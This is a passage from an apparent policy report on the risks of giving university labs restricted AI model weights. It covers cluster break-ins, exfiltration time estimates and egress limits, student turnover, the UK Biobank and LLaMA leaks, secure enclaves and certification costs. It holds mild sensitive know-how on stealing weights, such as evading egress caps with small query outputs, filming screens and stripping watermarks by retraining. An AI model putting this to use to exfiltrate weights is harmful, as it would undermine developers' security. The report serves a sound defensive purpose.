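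Someone who wants to use a dangerous model may not need to steal its weights. Few thieves have enough graphics processors to run the trillion-parameter model, but the cluster already does. An intruder with the student's account could submit a job that asks the model questions, then copy out the answers. A 2,000-word answer is about 12 kilobytes, too small for any practical limit on outgoing data to catch. The weights agreement could require a log of the questions, which would at least reveal the misuse.

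### The Tianjin claim

In April 2026, news outlets reported a claim that someone had stolen 10 petabytes of data from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, China, over about six months. Nobody has publicly verified the claim.

The figure is physically possible. Ten petabytes over six months averages about 5 gigabits per second. Large research centres have links of 100 gigabits per second or more, so the theft would have used about 5% of a 100-gigabit link. It is less plausible that nobody noticed for six months. But even if the thief took only 1% of the claimed amount, that would be 100 terabytes, or about 95 copies of a 1.05-terabyte model, at an average of 50 megabits per second.

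### What carries over to a campus cluster

Fugaku, Lengau and Tianjin are national centres, which are more tempting targets than a typical university cluster but usually have more security staff. Their records are therefore weak evidence of how often campus clusters are broken into, and nobody publishes that rate.

Campus clusters share many of the weaknesses of national centres because they are built from the same parts, including shared login nodes, users with keys for other sites and, often, a public status page. In some ways a campus cluster is worse off. It may accept ordinary campus passwords, and two or three administrators may look after it alongside their other work. It may also lack the overnight on-call staff that a national centre has.

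A break-in at another centre can also lead back to the campus, for example when a researcher with access to restricted weights has an account on a national machine. The developer would need to ask the lab where its members keep their keys, and forbid them from storing on other clusters any key that gives access to the weights.

### How long it takes to copy the weights

The time needed to copy a file over a network is

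t = 8S / (B × u)

where t is the time in seconds, S is the size of the file in bytes, B is the speed of the link in bits per second and u is the share of the link that the copier uses. The 8 converts bytes to bits. The table assumes full use of the link, so u is 1.

| Model | Size | At 10 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, two bytes each | 2 GB | 1.6 seconds | 2.7 minutes | 4.4 hours |
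| 40 billion parameters, two bytes each | 80 GB | 64 seconds | 1.8 hours | 7.4 days |
| About a trillion parameters, one byte each | 1.05 TB | 14 minutes | 23 hours | 97 days |

At 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a research network, a thief would finish copying any of these models before anyone reacted. A thief who used only a tenth of the link, to blend in with other traffic, would still have the largest one in 2 hours and 20 minutes.

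The Fugaku intrusion can be used to test the egress limits that RAND suggests. The intruders had at most about 100 hours from the start of 10 November until RIKEN cut off access. Under a cap of 1 megabit per second, they could have taken 45 gigabytes. The 1.05-terabyte model would have been too large to take, even in compressed form. The 80-gigabyte model would also have been too large at its original size, but at half a byte per parameter it shrinks to 20 gigabytes, which they could have taken in under two days. They could have taken the 2-gigabyte model in about four and a half hours.

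A cap on speed also still allows large transfers. One megabit per second adds up to about 324 gigabytes a month, compared with 1 gigabyte a month per researcher in RAND's example. The lab should also cap the total amount transferred and alert someone long before it reaches the size of the compressed model.

No centre could impose such a cap on the whole cluster, because a climate scientist with 10 terabytes of results would need two and a half years to download them at 1 megabit per second. The cap has to apply only to the machines that hold the weights, so the centre has to separate those machines from the rest.

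### Updating a machine that is always busy

Clusters are hard to update because somebody's job is always running. In late April 2026, several Japanese universities had to update theirs quickly. Institute of Science Tokyo's *Notice of Login Node and Open OnDemand Suspension* (2026) announced that it had closed the login nodes and web portal of its TSUBAME4 cluster to fix a security flaw. Users could log in again the next morning, and all the compute nodes were back by 4:15 p.m. Some users lost computing time and could ask for compensation.

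On 30 April, Osaka University's *Emergency Maintenance of SQUID and OCTOPUS* (2026) reported a "serious vulnerability" in two clusters. On 1 May, Hokkaido University disconnected all users from its login nodes for a little over two hours, according to its *Notice of Emergency Supercomputer Maintenance* (2026). The timing suggests a flaw in software that all of these clusters used. Closing the login nodes would make most sense if someone with an ordinary account could exploit the flaw.

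The operators of these campus machines acted quickly, but not every update is installed this fast. The Institute of Science Tokyo had scheduled a batch of security updates for the week of 11 May, and staff brought them forward only because the cluster was already closed (*Version Update for Applications on Compute Nodes*, 2026). Operators have to schedule updates in advance because users need notice and jobs can run for days, but the delay gives attackers more time.

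Some fixes take away tools that researchers need. On 25 May, Hokkaido University's *Regarding Temporary Restrictions on Certain Functions Due to Supercomputer Vulnerability Mitigation* (2026) announced the removal of five tools for finding errors in programs and measuring their speed, as a temporary protection against another flaw or perhaps the same one. The university could not say when they would return. Without them, a student whose fine-tuning run keeps crashing would have a much harder time finding out why.

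Unusual machines may depend on one company for updates. *Notice on the use of single tendering procedures* (2026), published by Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, shows RIKEN arranging to buy an update of Fugaku's security-related systems, such as its operating systems, without competitive bidding. Most university clusters, by contrast, use common processors and a standard version of Linux, so their staff can usually install a fix as soon as it is released.

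### NIST's guidance for clusters

NIST, whose SP 800-171 standard universities follow for NIH data, has written separate guidance for high-performance computing. SP 800-223, published in 2024, describes how clusters work, the threats they face and how operators can respond. SP 800-234, which NIST released as a draft for public comment in 2025, adapts 60 controls from the government's moderate baseline to clusters. It is an overlay, meaning a set of adjustments to an existing list of controls. Neither document binds a university unless a contract or funder requires it.

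SP 800-223 divides a cluster into four zones. The access zone contains the login nodes, the data-transfer nodes and any web portals. The management zone contains the servers that administrators use to run the system. The compute nodes and the file systems each have their own zone. Each zone should accept only the connections it needs from the others, so an intruder who breaks into a web portal does not automatically reach the administrators' servers.

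That separation failed at Fugaku, and RIKEN now says it will decide when to restart the machine only after it has separated public services from the management network and rebuilt the affected servers. The separation slows computing only a little, but it takes staff time, since someone has to design the boundaries and keep them up to date, and administrators have to go through an extra login whenever something breaks.

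A separate partition goes further by reserving some compute nodes for one project or one class of sensitive work. This keeps other users' jobs off the machines that hold the weights, which SL3 would require anyway, and gives the centre a place to apply an egress limit. The partition should have its own login node. Otherwise, the people who can open the weights would still share a computer with everyone else who uses the cluster.

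The largest cost of reserving nodes is paying for them while they sit idle, because other users cannot run jobs on them when the lab is not using them. Rikyu charges outside users 300 yen per graphics processor per hour before tax. Each processor has roughly 190 gigabytes of memory, so the trillion-parameter model, at 2 terabytes, would fit on 12 of them. Reserving 12 for a 30-day month would cost about 2.6 million yen, or $16,000 at the exchange rate in Tom's Hardware's *Japan’s most powerful supercomputer may have been hacked*. Fine-tuning the whole model would take several times as many processors. If the lab ran experiments for only six hours a day, three quarters of the money would pay for idle machines. A centre could lend the nodes to others overnight, but it would have to remove the weights and wipe the nodes each time.

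Encrypting whole disks hardly slows the system, but it only protects against someone who steals or finds a disk. Encrypting each project's files with a separate key is more useful for weights, because an intruder who gets into the storage servers sees only scrambled files. However, it slows reading and writing somewhat, and a lab that loses its key loses its fine-tuned models. With either method, a job has to decrypt the weights to use them, so an intruder who controls the compute node can still copy them from memory.

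Multi-factor login would have made many of the keys stolen in 2020 and at Fugaku useless on their own. Researchers dislike it more on clusters than elsewhere because they automate so much, and a script that fetches new results every night can't approve a login on a phone. Some centres issue a pass that lasts a day after one full login, which is a fair compromise for ordinary work. For restricted weights, the lab could do without unattended transfers, since few of its files should be leaving anyway.

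If a university makes all four changes, the lab gets something close to a small private cluster inside the large one, and other users notice little except longer queues. This would be much more secure than an ordinary project folder, but it would still fall short of SL3 as long as the researchers can read the weights file directly. The partition is best suited to a large, moderately dangerous model, while the small pathogen model still belongs on the isolated workstation.

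## Student turnover and leaks by authorised users

A better-designed cluster keeps outsiders away from the weights, but the lab's own members still need access, and most of them leave within a few years. The developer therefore has to consider leaks by former members as well as current ones.

### Who passes through a lab

A principal investigator may stay for decades, but few other people in the lab do. An American doctoral student typically stays five or six years, and a British one three or four. Postdoctoral researchers usually have contracts of one to three years, and some universities, including the University of California, cap their total time at about five years. Visitors stay for a few weeks to a year. In many American biomedical departments, new doctoral students spend roughly ten weeks in each of about three labs before choosing one. Undergraduates often join for a single semester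 or a summer. Collaborators at other universities can open the lab's project folder but may never appear on its staff page.

If a lab stays the same size, the number of people who have belonged to it over a period is

P = N(1 + T/τ)

where N is the number of members at any one time, T is the length of the period in years and τ is the average stay in years. The lab starts with N people, and each year about N/τ of them leave and the same number arrive. With eight members who stay three years on average, about 21 people pass through in five years. By the end, 13 of them have left.

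Because stays vary so much, it is more informative to apply the formula to each role separately. The stays below are assumptions for the hypothetical lab:

| Role | Places | Average stay | People in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal investigator | 1 | Whole period | 1 |
| Postdoctoral researchers | 2 | 2.5 years | 6 |
| Doctoral students | 4 | 5 years | 8 |
| Visiting student | 1 | 6 months | 11 |
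| Total | 8 | | 26 |

The one visiting position accounts for 11 of the 26 people. Denying visitors access to the weights would reduce the total to 15, and the lab would lose very little, since a six-month visitor can usually work on something else.

The formula counts people but doesn't measure the chance of a leak, which depends on who they are and what the system lets them do. Twenty-six people who can use the model only in a locked room may well be a smaller risk than three who keep it on their laptops. The formula also leaves out the cluster's administrators and any outside collaborators, so the developer should ask for those names too.

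### When a student leaves

Suppose the doctoral student who downloaded the weights finishes her thesis in June and starts a job at a biotechnology company in September.

A departing student's account is the first thing to deal with. The university may not close it until the student registry records that she has graduated, which can be months after she stops coming in. If she and the investigator still have a paper to finish, he may ask IT to keep her on as a guest for another year. The cluster may also have its own list of users, which the investigator renews annually, and a busy investigator may renew every name without checking. DTU's identity system held four times as many former users as active ones, although not all of those records were necessarily working logins. Attackers do use old accounts, including alumni accounts at one British university.

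A student who leaves the lab may still be able to log in to the cluster after the university disables her campus account, if the cluster checks SSH keys separately from the campus directory. She also knows the shared passwords, such as the one for the lab workstation, and perhaps the door code. The lab in the table loses between three and four people a year, so it would have to change these every three or four months, each time someone leaves. Giving each person their own login would avoid most of this work.

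A student who leaves the lab may still have copies of the weights. If the university owns her laptop, IT can wipe it when she returns it. If she owns it, the university normally can't insist on searching it, and her private cloud storage may have kept a copy of the project folder since her first year.

The fine-tuned versions are harder to deal with because the departing student spent two years making them and her thesis depends on them. Academics routinely take their code and data to the next job, often with their supervisor's approval, and she might do the same with a fine-tuned model without thinking of it as restricted. This is probably more common than deliberate theft. Someone who stays in the lab may also copy her whole folder before the centre deletes it, which preserves the lab's work but creates another copy of the weights.

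A student who has left the lab still knows where the weights are, who resets passwords and roughly how much data a user can export before anyone notices. The lab can make some of this knowledge useless by moving the files and changing the limits.

A good departure procedure would take an afternoon. Before a student's last day, the investigator tells the computing centre that she is leaving, and the centre removes her from the project group and cancels her keys. The student and the investigator go through the list of copies, delete hers and sign a statement. The developer could make this more reliable by giving each person's access an end date, so that the account closes even if everyone forgets about it. The lab would still have to take the student's word that she had deleted any private copies.

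### Careless researchers at UK Biobank

UK Biobank, a British charity that holds health data on about 500,000 volunteers, has more experience of relying on researchers' promises than almost any other organisation. Its access scheme closely resembles the proposed vetted-access tier. According to UK Biobank (2026), an institution must show a record of genuine health research, and staff check each applicant's background and screen their name with sanctions software. The institution then signs a contract that forbids sharing the data and requires deleting it after three years, and it must confirm every year that it is complying. UK Biobank has approved over 20,000 scientists.

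From 2012, these scientists downloaded the data to their own computers. By mid-2024, more than 4,000 projects had received copies, stripped of names and addresses. UK Biobank then moved nearly all new work to a cloud platform and stopped researchers from downloading the original files. They could still download their results, and nobody checked beforehand whether a results file contained records of individual volunteers.

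The first leaks to attract wide attention were accidents. Journals increasingly ask scientists to publish their code, and some scientists uploaded volunteers' data along with their code to GitHub, a code-sharing site. Geekweek's *Alarm wokół UK Biobank. Badacze mogli przypadkowo publikować wrażliwe dane zdrowotne*, a Polish summary of a Guardian investigation, reports that between July and December 2025, UK Biobank sent GitHub about 80 legal requests to remove files. One file held hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 people. With one volunteer's permission, the journalists used the volunteer's month and year of birth and details of a major operation to find a matching record.

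UK Biobank responded with compulsory training and daily automated scans for misplaced data. It also suspended a major US university because a researcher there had been careless. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* required researchers to register their public code accounts by 30 April 2026 and, from that date, to check new files with a scanning tool before posting them.

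A lab with restricted weights could make the same mistake, since AI researchers also publish code, often with their fine-tuned models. The developer could scan public sites for its model, as UK Biobank does for its data. Large files would be fairly easy to spot, but small adapters would be harder.

### Volunteers' data on a shopping site

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff reviewed more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either data that anyone could already download or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer volunteers' records. The data minister said that at least one of the three seemed to cover all 500,000 volunteers (Murray, 2026, *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*). Alibaba removed the listings,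 and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

The News' *UK health data of 500,000 people listed for sale in China* reports Murray as saying that three Chinese research institutions had downloaded the data legitimately. UK Biobank's investigators published a more complicated account in June:

- **Second Xiangya Hospital:** the principal investigator said that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's login, exported the data and offered it for sale.
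- **Tongji Hospital:** the principal investigator said that a temporary employee, also unregistered, had done the same through another registered researcher's account.
- **Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital and China-Japan Union Hospital:** a screenshot in the listing matched their joint project, but the dataset that Chao-Yang's investigator obtained from the seller matched a different project, led by a hospital in Shanghai. UK Biobank had not found an explanation by June.

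UK Biobank believes that in all three cases the people responsible altered the files before exporting them. The platform blocked export of the original files but allowed researchers to export anything they had made from them. The investigators relied heavily on what the hospitals told them and could verify little of it independently.

The investigation found no sign of a break-in, though some newspapers called this a hack and SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* still calls it an attack. At least two of the people involved were unauthorised and used a login borrowed from an authorised user. A more thorough check on the registered researcher would not have revealed them. In an ordinary lab, this could happen when a registered student is ill, a visitor needs a result by Friday, and the student sends over her password. The system would then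 record everything the visitor does under the student's name.

Two-factor authentication makes lending a login less convenient, but the owner can still approve the request on her phone. A lab with dangerous weights could require people to show their faces to a guard or a camera at the door of the isolated room. For remote work, the lab would have to rely mostly on people believing that they will lose access if they lend a password.

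An independent expert who reviewed the case concluded that UK Biobank might not have known about the sale without the email. Its platform provider looked for unusual downloads only after they had happened, and none of its controls for finding exposed data picked up the Xianyu listings.

UK Biobank did much better at tracing the source. It gives researchers coded identifiers in place of volunteers' names, and it could match the identifiers in a screenshot to the project that had received them. A developer could likewise make tiny changes to the weights it sends to each lab, so that a leaked copy reveals which lab had it. A careful thief could try to remove this fingerprint by training the model further, and finding the culprit wouldn't undo the leak. But lab members might be more careful if they knew that a leak would be traced to them.

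### Seven months without the platform

At the government's request, UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone on 23 April and stopped analyses that were still running. It emailed 28,582 researchers, almost none of whom had done anything wrong, and told them to expect the platform back in early May. Some replied that they would miss thesis deadlines.

Closing the platform did not affect the copies researchers had already downloaded. Around 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before August 2024. About 700 institutions with expired contracts had not confirmed that they had deleted their copies. Many may have deleted the files without answering the reminder, but UK Biobank can't tell which. In a House of Lords debate, the science minister, Lord Vallance, called this leftover data the "most vulnerable" (Hansard, *UK Biobank Data*, 2026). He said that UK Biobank would give institutions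 no further access until they proved they had deleted the data.

An institution can show that a folder is empty, but it cannot show that a student who left in 2021 has no copy. UK Biobank's contract lets it audit institutions, and its investigators recommended auditing a selection of them based on risk. A developer sharing model weights should start such audits in the first year, while the people who made the copies are still in the lab.

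The campaign group medConfidential makes a broader complaint in *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*. UK Biobank says it follows the Five Safes, a British framework for research on sensitive data, but it described "safe settings" as a contract with strict security requirements. The official definition calls for an environment that prevents unauthorised use. medConfidential is right that a contract is different from such an environment, and the access schemes described at the start of this report mostly offer the contract.

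Even before the incident, UK Biobank was planning to check exported files. It wanted an automated system because it estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. In *A message to our participants*, UK Biobank's chief executive, Collins, also promised a strict limit on the size of exported files. But small datasets, like small models, could still fit within such a limit. A table with 40 bytes of information on each of 500,000 people takes up only 20 megabytes.

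In a later notice in *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026) set out a plan for a phased reopening from September. At first, researchers would be unable to download any results. Staff would then check a limited number of files by hand, and an automated system would take over by early 2027. Access would go only to researchers and institutions that had completed their training, submitted their reports and deleted data from finished projects.

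The platform did not reopen in September. On 22 October, Collins announced that an independent security company had confirmed that it met the security requirements, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). When that article appeared on 13 November, UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control national health data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a briefing on the staged reopening on 16 December, nearly eight months after the closure. According to SC Media, the new platform will require two-factor login and will log people out after 15 minutes of inactivity. Some researchers who left volunteers' data in their code repositories are still barred.

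A vetted-access tier could repeat UK Biobank's mistake by copying its export rule. If researchers must leave the original weights on the system but can take out their results, they can also take out a fine-tuned model, which is a result and contains nearly everything in the original. The system should release only what the agreement lists as safe to publish.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. The larger models competed with the best of the time. Academic researchers and people in industry labs, government and civil society organisations could apply for the weights by filling in a form. Meta later said it had received more than 100,000 requests, far too many to check each applicant by phoning their colleagues.

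On 3 March, someone posted the weights as a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of the file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. The four models totalled about 235 gigabytes, which many home computers could store. Someone also proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page, supposedly to save the company bandwidth.

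Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but said it would continue to share its models with researchers. It also asked GitHub and other sites to remove copies of the weights and tools for downloading them. These removals made the files a little harder to find but could not delete the copies on people's own machines. Within about a week of the leak, a programmer had published free software that ran the smallest model on a laptop. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta asking how it had assessed the risks of releasing the model. The next month Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

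Nobody has publicly established who leaked LLaMA. It could have been a student, a company employee or someone who lied on the application form. The leak is therefore weak evidence about universities in particular, though it is good evidence that a licence and a short review cannot protect weights that thousands of people want.

The leaker probably didn't do it for money, since the files were free. Many people in AI believed then, and many still do, that models should be open, and they saw the leak as a public service. An insider with this motive could have a clean record and no debts. Leaking a model trained on pathogens would attract less sympathy, but a doctoral student might sincerely believe that the developer is exaggerating the danger to protect its business.

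### A former student in Sydney

In June 2025, police in New South Wales arrested a former student of Western Sydney University and charged her with 20 offences. Police allege that she first broke into the university's systems in 2021 to get cheaper parking on campus, later changed her marks, and eventually threatened to sell other students' information on the dark web.

If the police are right, the university struggled for about four years to keep out someone it had taught. The alleged motive also changed over time, so an interview about loyalty or money at the start of her degree would probably have found nothing. However, the case involved administrative systems and personal data. No student has publicly been shown to have stolen restricted weights, but this is only mildly reassuring because few universities have held any.

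Smaller incidents seem fairly common, judging by how many institutions in the British survey reported unauthorised access by students and staff. Some may have been as minor as a student opening the wrong folder.

### Screening the people in the lab

Companies can do much of the screening that SL3 requires because they can make the checks a condition of the job. Many American universities also run criminal record checks on new employees. They usually know less about doctoral students, whom they admit based on marks, references and an interview about research. They may accept a visiting student based on little more than an email from a colleague.

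In the United States, anyone who handles certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, must already pass a security risk assessment by the FBI, and this includes students. The FBI checks for anything that legally bars a person from access, such as a serious criminal conviction, and researchers must renew their approval at least every three years. For the most dangerous agents, the university must also judge whether each person is suitable and continue to monitor them. It would be odd to give students access to a model trained to design such agents without screening them at all.

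The FBI checks people who want access to certain pathogens because Congress passed a law about pathogens. Neither a developer nor a university can order the same check for someone who wants to use a model, but they could adopt the parts of the pathogen rules that need no new law. The lab's principal investigator and someone outside the lab could write a short assessment of each person, and lab members could have a confidential way to raise concerns. This would be manageable with five or six people on the access list.

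The law also limits how a university can choose those names. American universities that receive federal money may not discriminate against students by race or national origin, and employers generally may not prefer citizens to permanent residents or refugees unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that it had demanded unnecessary documents from permanent residents during export-control checks. In Britain, the Equality Act treats nationality as part of race. A lab that kept Chinese students off a project because of the UK Biobank case would risk a lawsuit. It would also treat those students unfairly, since the person who reported the sale was apparently a researcher in China.

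Governments sometimes restrict access by nationality. In Britain, students from most countries outside Europe need clearance from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme before postgraduate study in certain sensitive subjects, although the scheme exempts several allies, including the United States and Japan. US export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even when it happens inside the United States. Research that scientists are free to publish is largely exempt from these rules, but material that a company supplies under a secrecy agreement generally isn't.

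Restricted weights could fall under these export rules. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. Since the policy can change quickly, the lab should ask the university's export control office before deciding who will work on the model. A nationality restriction would be a serious obstacle, because more than half of US doctorates in computer science go to students on temporary visas.

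Some universities would refuse the project. Stanford, for example, has long had a policy against most research that is secret or that excludes people by citizenship. Such rules protect students from spending years on work they can't discuss or publish. A vetted-access licence should therefore leave researchers free to publish their findings, even if they can't publish the model. If the developer insists on approving every paper, many good researchers will decline, and the developer's safeguards will get less outside testing.

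Screening has only a modest benefit, even when a university is allowed and willing to do it. A check can catch a false identity or a relevant conviction, but most people who later misuse their access have neither. The FBI concluded that a scientist with a security clearance at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Circumstances also change during a five-year doctorate, and a student who was content when she started may later run out of funding and become angry with her supervisor. Giving fewer people access and preventing them from copying the file would protect the weights without anyone having to judge who is trustworthy.

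### Company insiders leak too

Companies have dishonest and careless staff too. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied confidential documents about Google's AI computing systems to a personal account for about a year. Prosecutors said he pasted the contents into a notes program on his work laptop and saved them as PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. Google took a long time to notice, even though it has far better security than any university lab.

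Recipients at companies can leak weights too. In January 2024, an unreleased model from Mistral, a French AI company, appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of it. A developer that shares weights with commercial partners but not with universities would still risk this kind of leak.

Companies may also give more people access to the weights. SL3 allows up to 100 people to use them through a system that caps their output. If those people stay three years on average, 267 people would have access over five years by the headcount formula, compared with 21 at the hypothetical lab. Sending the weights to that lab would therefore increase the total by about 8%. But the lab's 21 people could copy the weights file, while the 267 at a company that met SL3 would be limited in what they could take out.

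## What secure enclaves at universities achieve and cost

A university can protect a model without securing its whole network by building a secure enclave, a separate computing environment with its own access rules and monitoring, where researchers do their restricted work. Enclaves are the strongest argument for letting universities hold dangerous weights, because many of the break-ins and stray copies described so far involved systems with much weaker controls.

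According to Michigan State University's *MSU achieves key research security milestone* (2026), the university's Regulated Research Enclave runs in the cloud and is fully isolated from the campus network. Someone who broke into the campus network would still have to find a separate way into the enclave. In April 2026, outside assessors found that the enclave met all 110 requirements of SP 800-171, the standard that NIH also uses.

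### How a university builds an enclave

A university setting up an enclave first decides what belongs inside it. For model weights, that would have to include the storage, graphics processors, backups and login servers, because an intruder who controls any of them may be able to reach the weights. Laboratory equipment can also belong inside. Purdue University's *Purdue obtains federal cybersecurity certification* describes how the Aerospace Sciences Lab set up its own certified systems to connect to the university's enclave. A lab that only wants to study a model should leave its instruments out, since every extra machine needs protection.

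Johns Hopkins University connects its compliant research systems to its central identity and access services, according to COGR's *Getting Ready* (2025), a set of presentations by research administrators. This saves work and can close an account promptly when someone leaves, but an intruder who breaks into the campus directory could then get into the enclave. Separate enclave accounts avoid that risk but give staff a second list to keep up to date. Both designs can comply with SP 800-171, so a developer would have to ask which one the university uses.

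Researchers often reach an enclave through a virtual desktop, which shows them the screen of a computer inside it. Their laptop only sends keystrokes and receives a picture, so the model weights never have to reach it. Staff can also turn off copying and pasting between the two machines.

Someone using a virtual desktop can still copy a small file by filming the laptop screen. If a program displayed the weights as text, at 2,500 bytes per screen and one screen per second, recording the compressed biology model would take about 56 hours. The compressed trillion-parameter model would take more than six years. A virtual desktop therefore protects the large model well, but people using the small one must also work in a room where nobody can bring a camera.

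The enclave also has to control data transfers. Johns Hopkins blocks connections to outside sites unless they are on an approved list, sends most file transfers through two managed tools, and logs activity. The approved list includes GitHub. The university tells users not to upload data there, but unless the enclave also blocks uploads, the university is relying on users to comply.

An enclave needs staff to read its logs, install updates, add new users and remove old ones. CASC, the coalition of academic computing centres, says compliance also takes time from lawyers, compliance officers and research administrators. The university has to pay for much of this work even when hardly anyone is using the enclave.

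Finally, staff compare each requirement with what the system does. An outside assessor may then repeat the comparison by reading documents, interviewing people and testing some of the controls.

In the hypothetical lab, an enclave would eliminate three of the eight copies of the weights: those on the student's laptop, in its cloud backup and on the lab workstation. The other five would remain, but all inside the enclave's boundary, where staff can find and delete them. This is a large improvement for a group that previously relied on somebody remembering to delete a file.

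### Three routes to an enclave

CASC's 2025 paper compares three ways to get a compliant system:

| Route | Time | Cost | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system on site | At least a year | Large purchase at the start | Steady, heavy computing |
| Upgrade of an existing health-data system | Less than a new system | Often less daunting than cloud | Universities with medical research |
| Cloud | Can be quick to set up | Three to eight times on-site cost for heavy computing | Documents and occasional computing |

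To meet NIH's rules, more than half of CASC's members chose the second route, upgrading systems that already complied with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, to SP 800-171. This makes sense for genomic data, because the medical researchers who already use these systems often use that data too. If model weights are to be stored on such a system, the developer should check how many of its existing users and administrators could access them.

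A cloud provider can supply machines within days, but it meets only some of the requirements. Michigan State started reviewing its support for regulated research in autumn 2021 and received its certificate about four and a half years later, using a cloud system and an outside partner. Other universities may be faster, since Michigan State had to build a whole programme as well as an enclave.

CASC takes its cloud cost estimate from several studies, and cites a 2020 conference presentation for it. Prices for graphics processors have changed a great deal since then. The comparison also depends on how often the lab uses the machines. On-site hardware costs the same whether or not anyone uses it, while a cloud customer can switch machines off. If k is the cloud price as a multiple of the on-site price for machines that run all the time, and u is the share of the time the lab needs them, cloud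 is cheaper when

k × u < 1

A lab that runs experiments for six hours a day uses its machines a quarter of the time (u = 0.25). If cloud computing costs three times as much per hour as on-site machines, the lab would spend 25% less on cloud than on buying machines. If it costs eight times as much, the lab would spend twice as much on cloud. A lab that plans one short series of experiments should therefore consider cloud first, but a lab that fine-tunes large models every day probably shouldn't.

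CASC also mentions that some institutions subscribe to another university's enclave. Sharing has a security advantage for weights too, because thieves have fewer targets when ten labs use one good enclave than when each lab has its own.

### What the cost figures leave out

CASC reports two sets of figures, one from COGR's survey of its member institutions and the other from Federal Register estimates for CMMC, the Defense Department's certification scheme.

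| Item | Smaller institution | Larger institution |
|---|---|---|
| COGR survey: IT | $12,500 | about $147,000 |
| COGR survey: preparation and training | $7,400 | $65,555 |
| Federal Register: self-assessment, three years | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| Federal Register: outside assessment, three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |

In the COGR survey, a smaller institution is one that spends less than $100 million a year on research and development. COGR published the results in January 2025, before NIH's deadline, so some members had probably not finished spending.

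These amounts look affordable for a university, but CASC warns that they leave out new or upgraded high-performance computers and software. A fully isolated system also needs its own networking, storage, login system and staff, and CASC says the total could reach millions of dollars a year. CASC gives no breakdown, so its figure is more an informed warning than an estimate. It is still a better guide to the cost of an enclave for a large model than the Federal Register figures, which mostly cover the cost of having the work checked.

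Security certification costs small organisations a lot per person. The head of a five-person defence contractor told a congressional hearing in November 2026 that his firm had received a quote of just under $200,000 to prepare for an outside assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. A lab of eight that tried to certify its own server might face a similar bill.

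Sharing makes an enclave much cheaper per user. More than 150 researchers and support staff use Purdue's. If an enclave of that size cost $2 million a year, an invented figure within CASC's range, the cost would be about $13,000 per user. If the hypothetical lab were the only user, the cost would be $250,000 per member, which is more than most of them earn. A developer that wants small labs to use enclaves should expect to send them to a shared one or pay for a dedicated one.

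### Who pays at Washington University in St. Louis

WashU lets researchers keep NIH's controlled-access data only in its central Research Infrastructure Services (RIS) facility or another facility it has certified, so a principal investigator can't keep the data on a lab workstation just by promising to secure it. New projects must start in one of these facilities. Data already on individual lab servers and other small systems must move to one when the lab renews its agreement with NIH.

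A WashU department with a large cluster may try to qualify it. The department must pay to make the cluster compliant and keep it compliant, hire an outside party to identify the gaps, and give the university's security officer documents showing that the cluster complies. WashU will vouch for the cluster to NIH only after the department has done this. Departments that want a separate system therefore bear the cost, which encourages everyone else to use the shared one.

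WashU Research Infrastructure Services (RIS) chose to apply SP 800-171 to its whole infrastructure instead of a few systems. In 2026 it therefore required every user, including those with no controlled data, to sign an annual statement and take insider-threat training. RIS's *User Attestation & Training* (2026) says the security training takes 10 minutes. Users had until 30 September to finish or risk losing access.

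Raising the standard for everyone makes a physics student's carelessness less likely to endanger a geneticist's files, but it also keeps many people inside the security boundary. WashU would do better to keep dangerous weights in a small part of RIS reserved for the few people who need them. Ten minutes of training would do little to stop a dishonest person among them.

### What CMMC checks

NIH relies on signed statements, while the Defense Department planned to send in outside assessors. CMMC has three levels:

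| Level | Information | Requirements | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | Basic safeguards | Self-assessment every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | The 110 requirements of SP 800-171 | Self-assessment or outside assessment every three years |
| 3 | The most valuable of this information | Level 2 plus 24 requirements from SP 800-172 | Government assessment every three years |

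At Level 2, an official must also confirm every year that the assessment is still correct (COGR, 2025). Level 3 adds 24 requirements, which CU Boulder's *CMMC Requirements* lists. They include penetration tests and a round-the-clock security team but not dual authorisation, so a developer that wants two people to approve every export would have to ask for that separately.

The Defense Department planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 and required self-assessments. Phase 2, due on 10 November 2026, would have required outside certification at Level 2 for many contracts. Level 3 would have followed in 2027, and the full scheme in 2028. On 13 July 2026, the department suspended everything after Phase 1 and ordered a 60-day review, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. The department said the scheme's costs were driving innovative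 companies out of defence work.

Contractors must still meet SP 800-171. Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* says the suspension changes only how and when outside assessors check compliance. For now, the Pentagon relies on self-assessments and a few government inspections. In early September it told contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from existing contracts.

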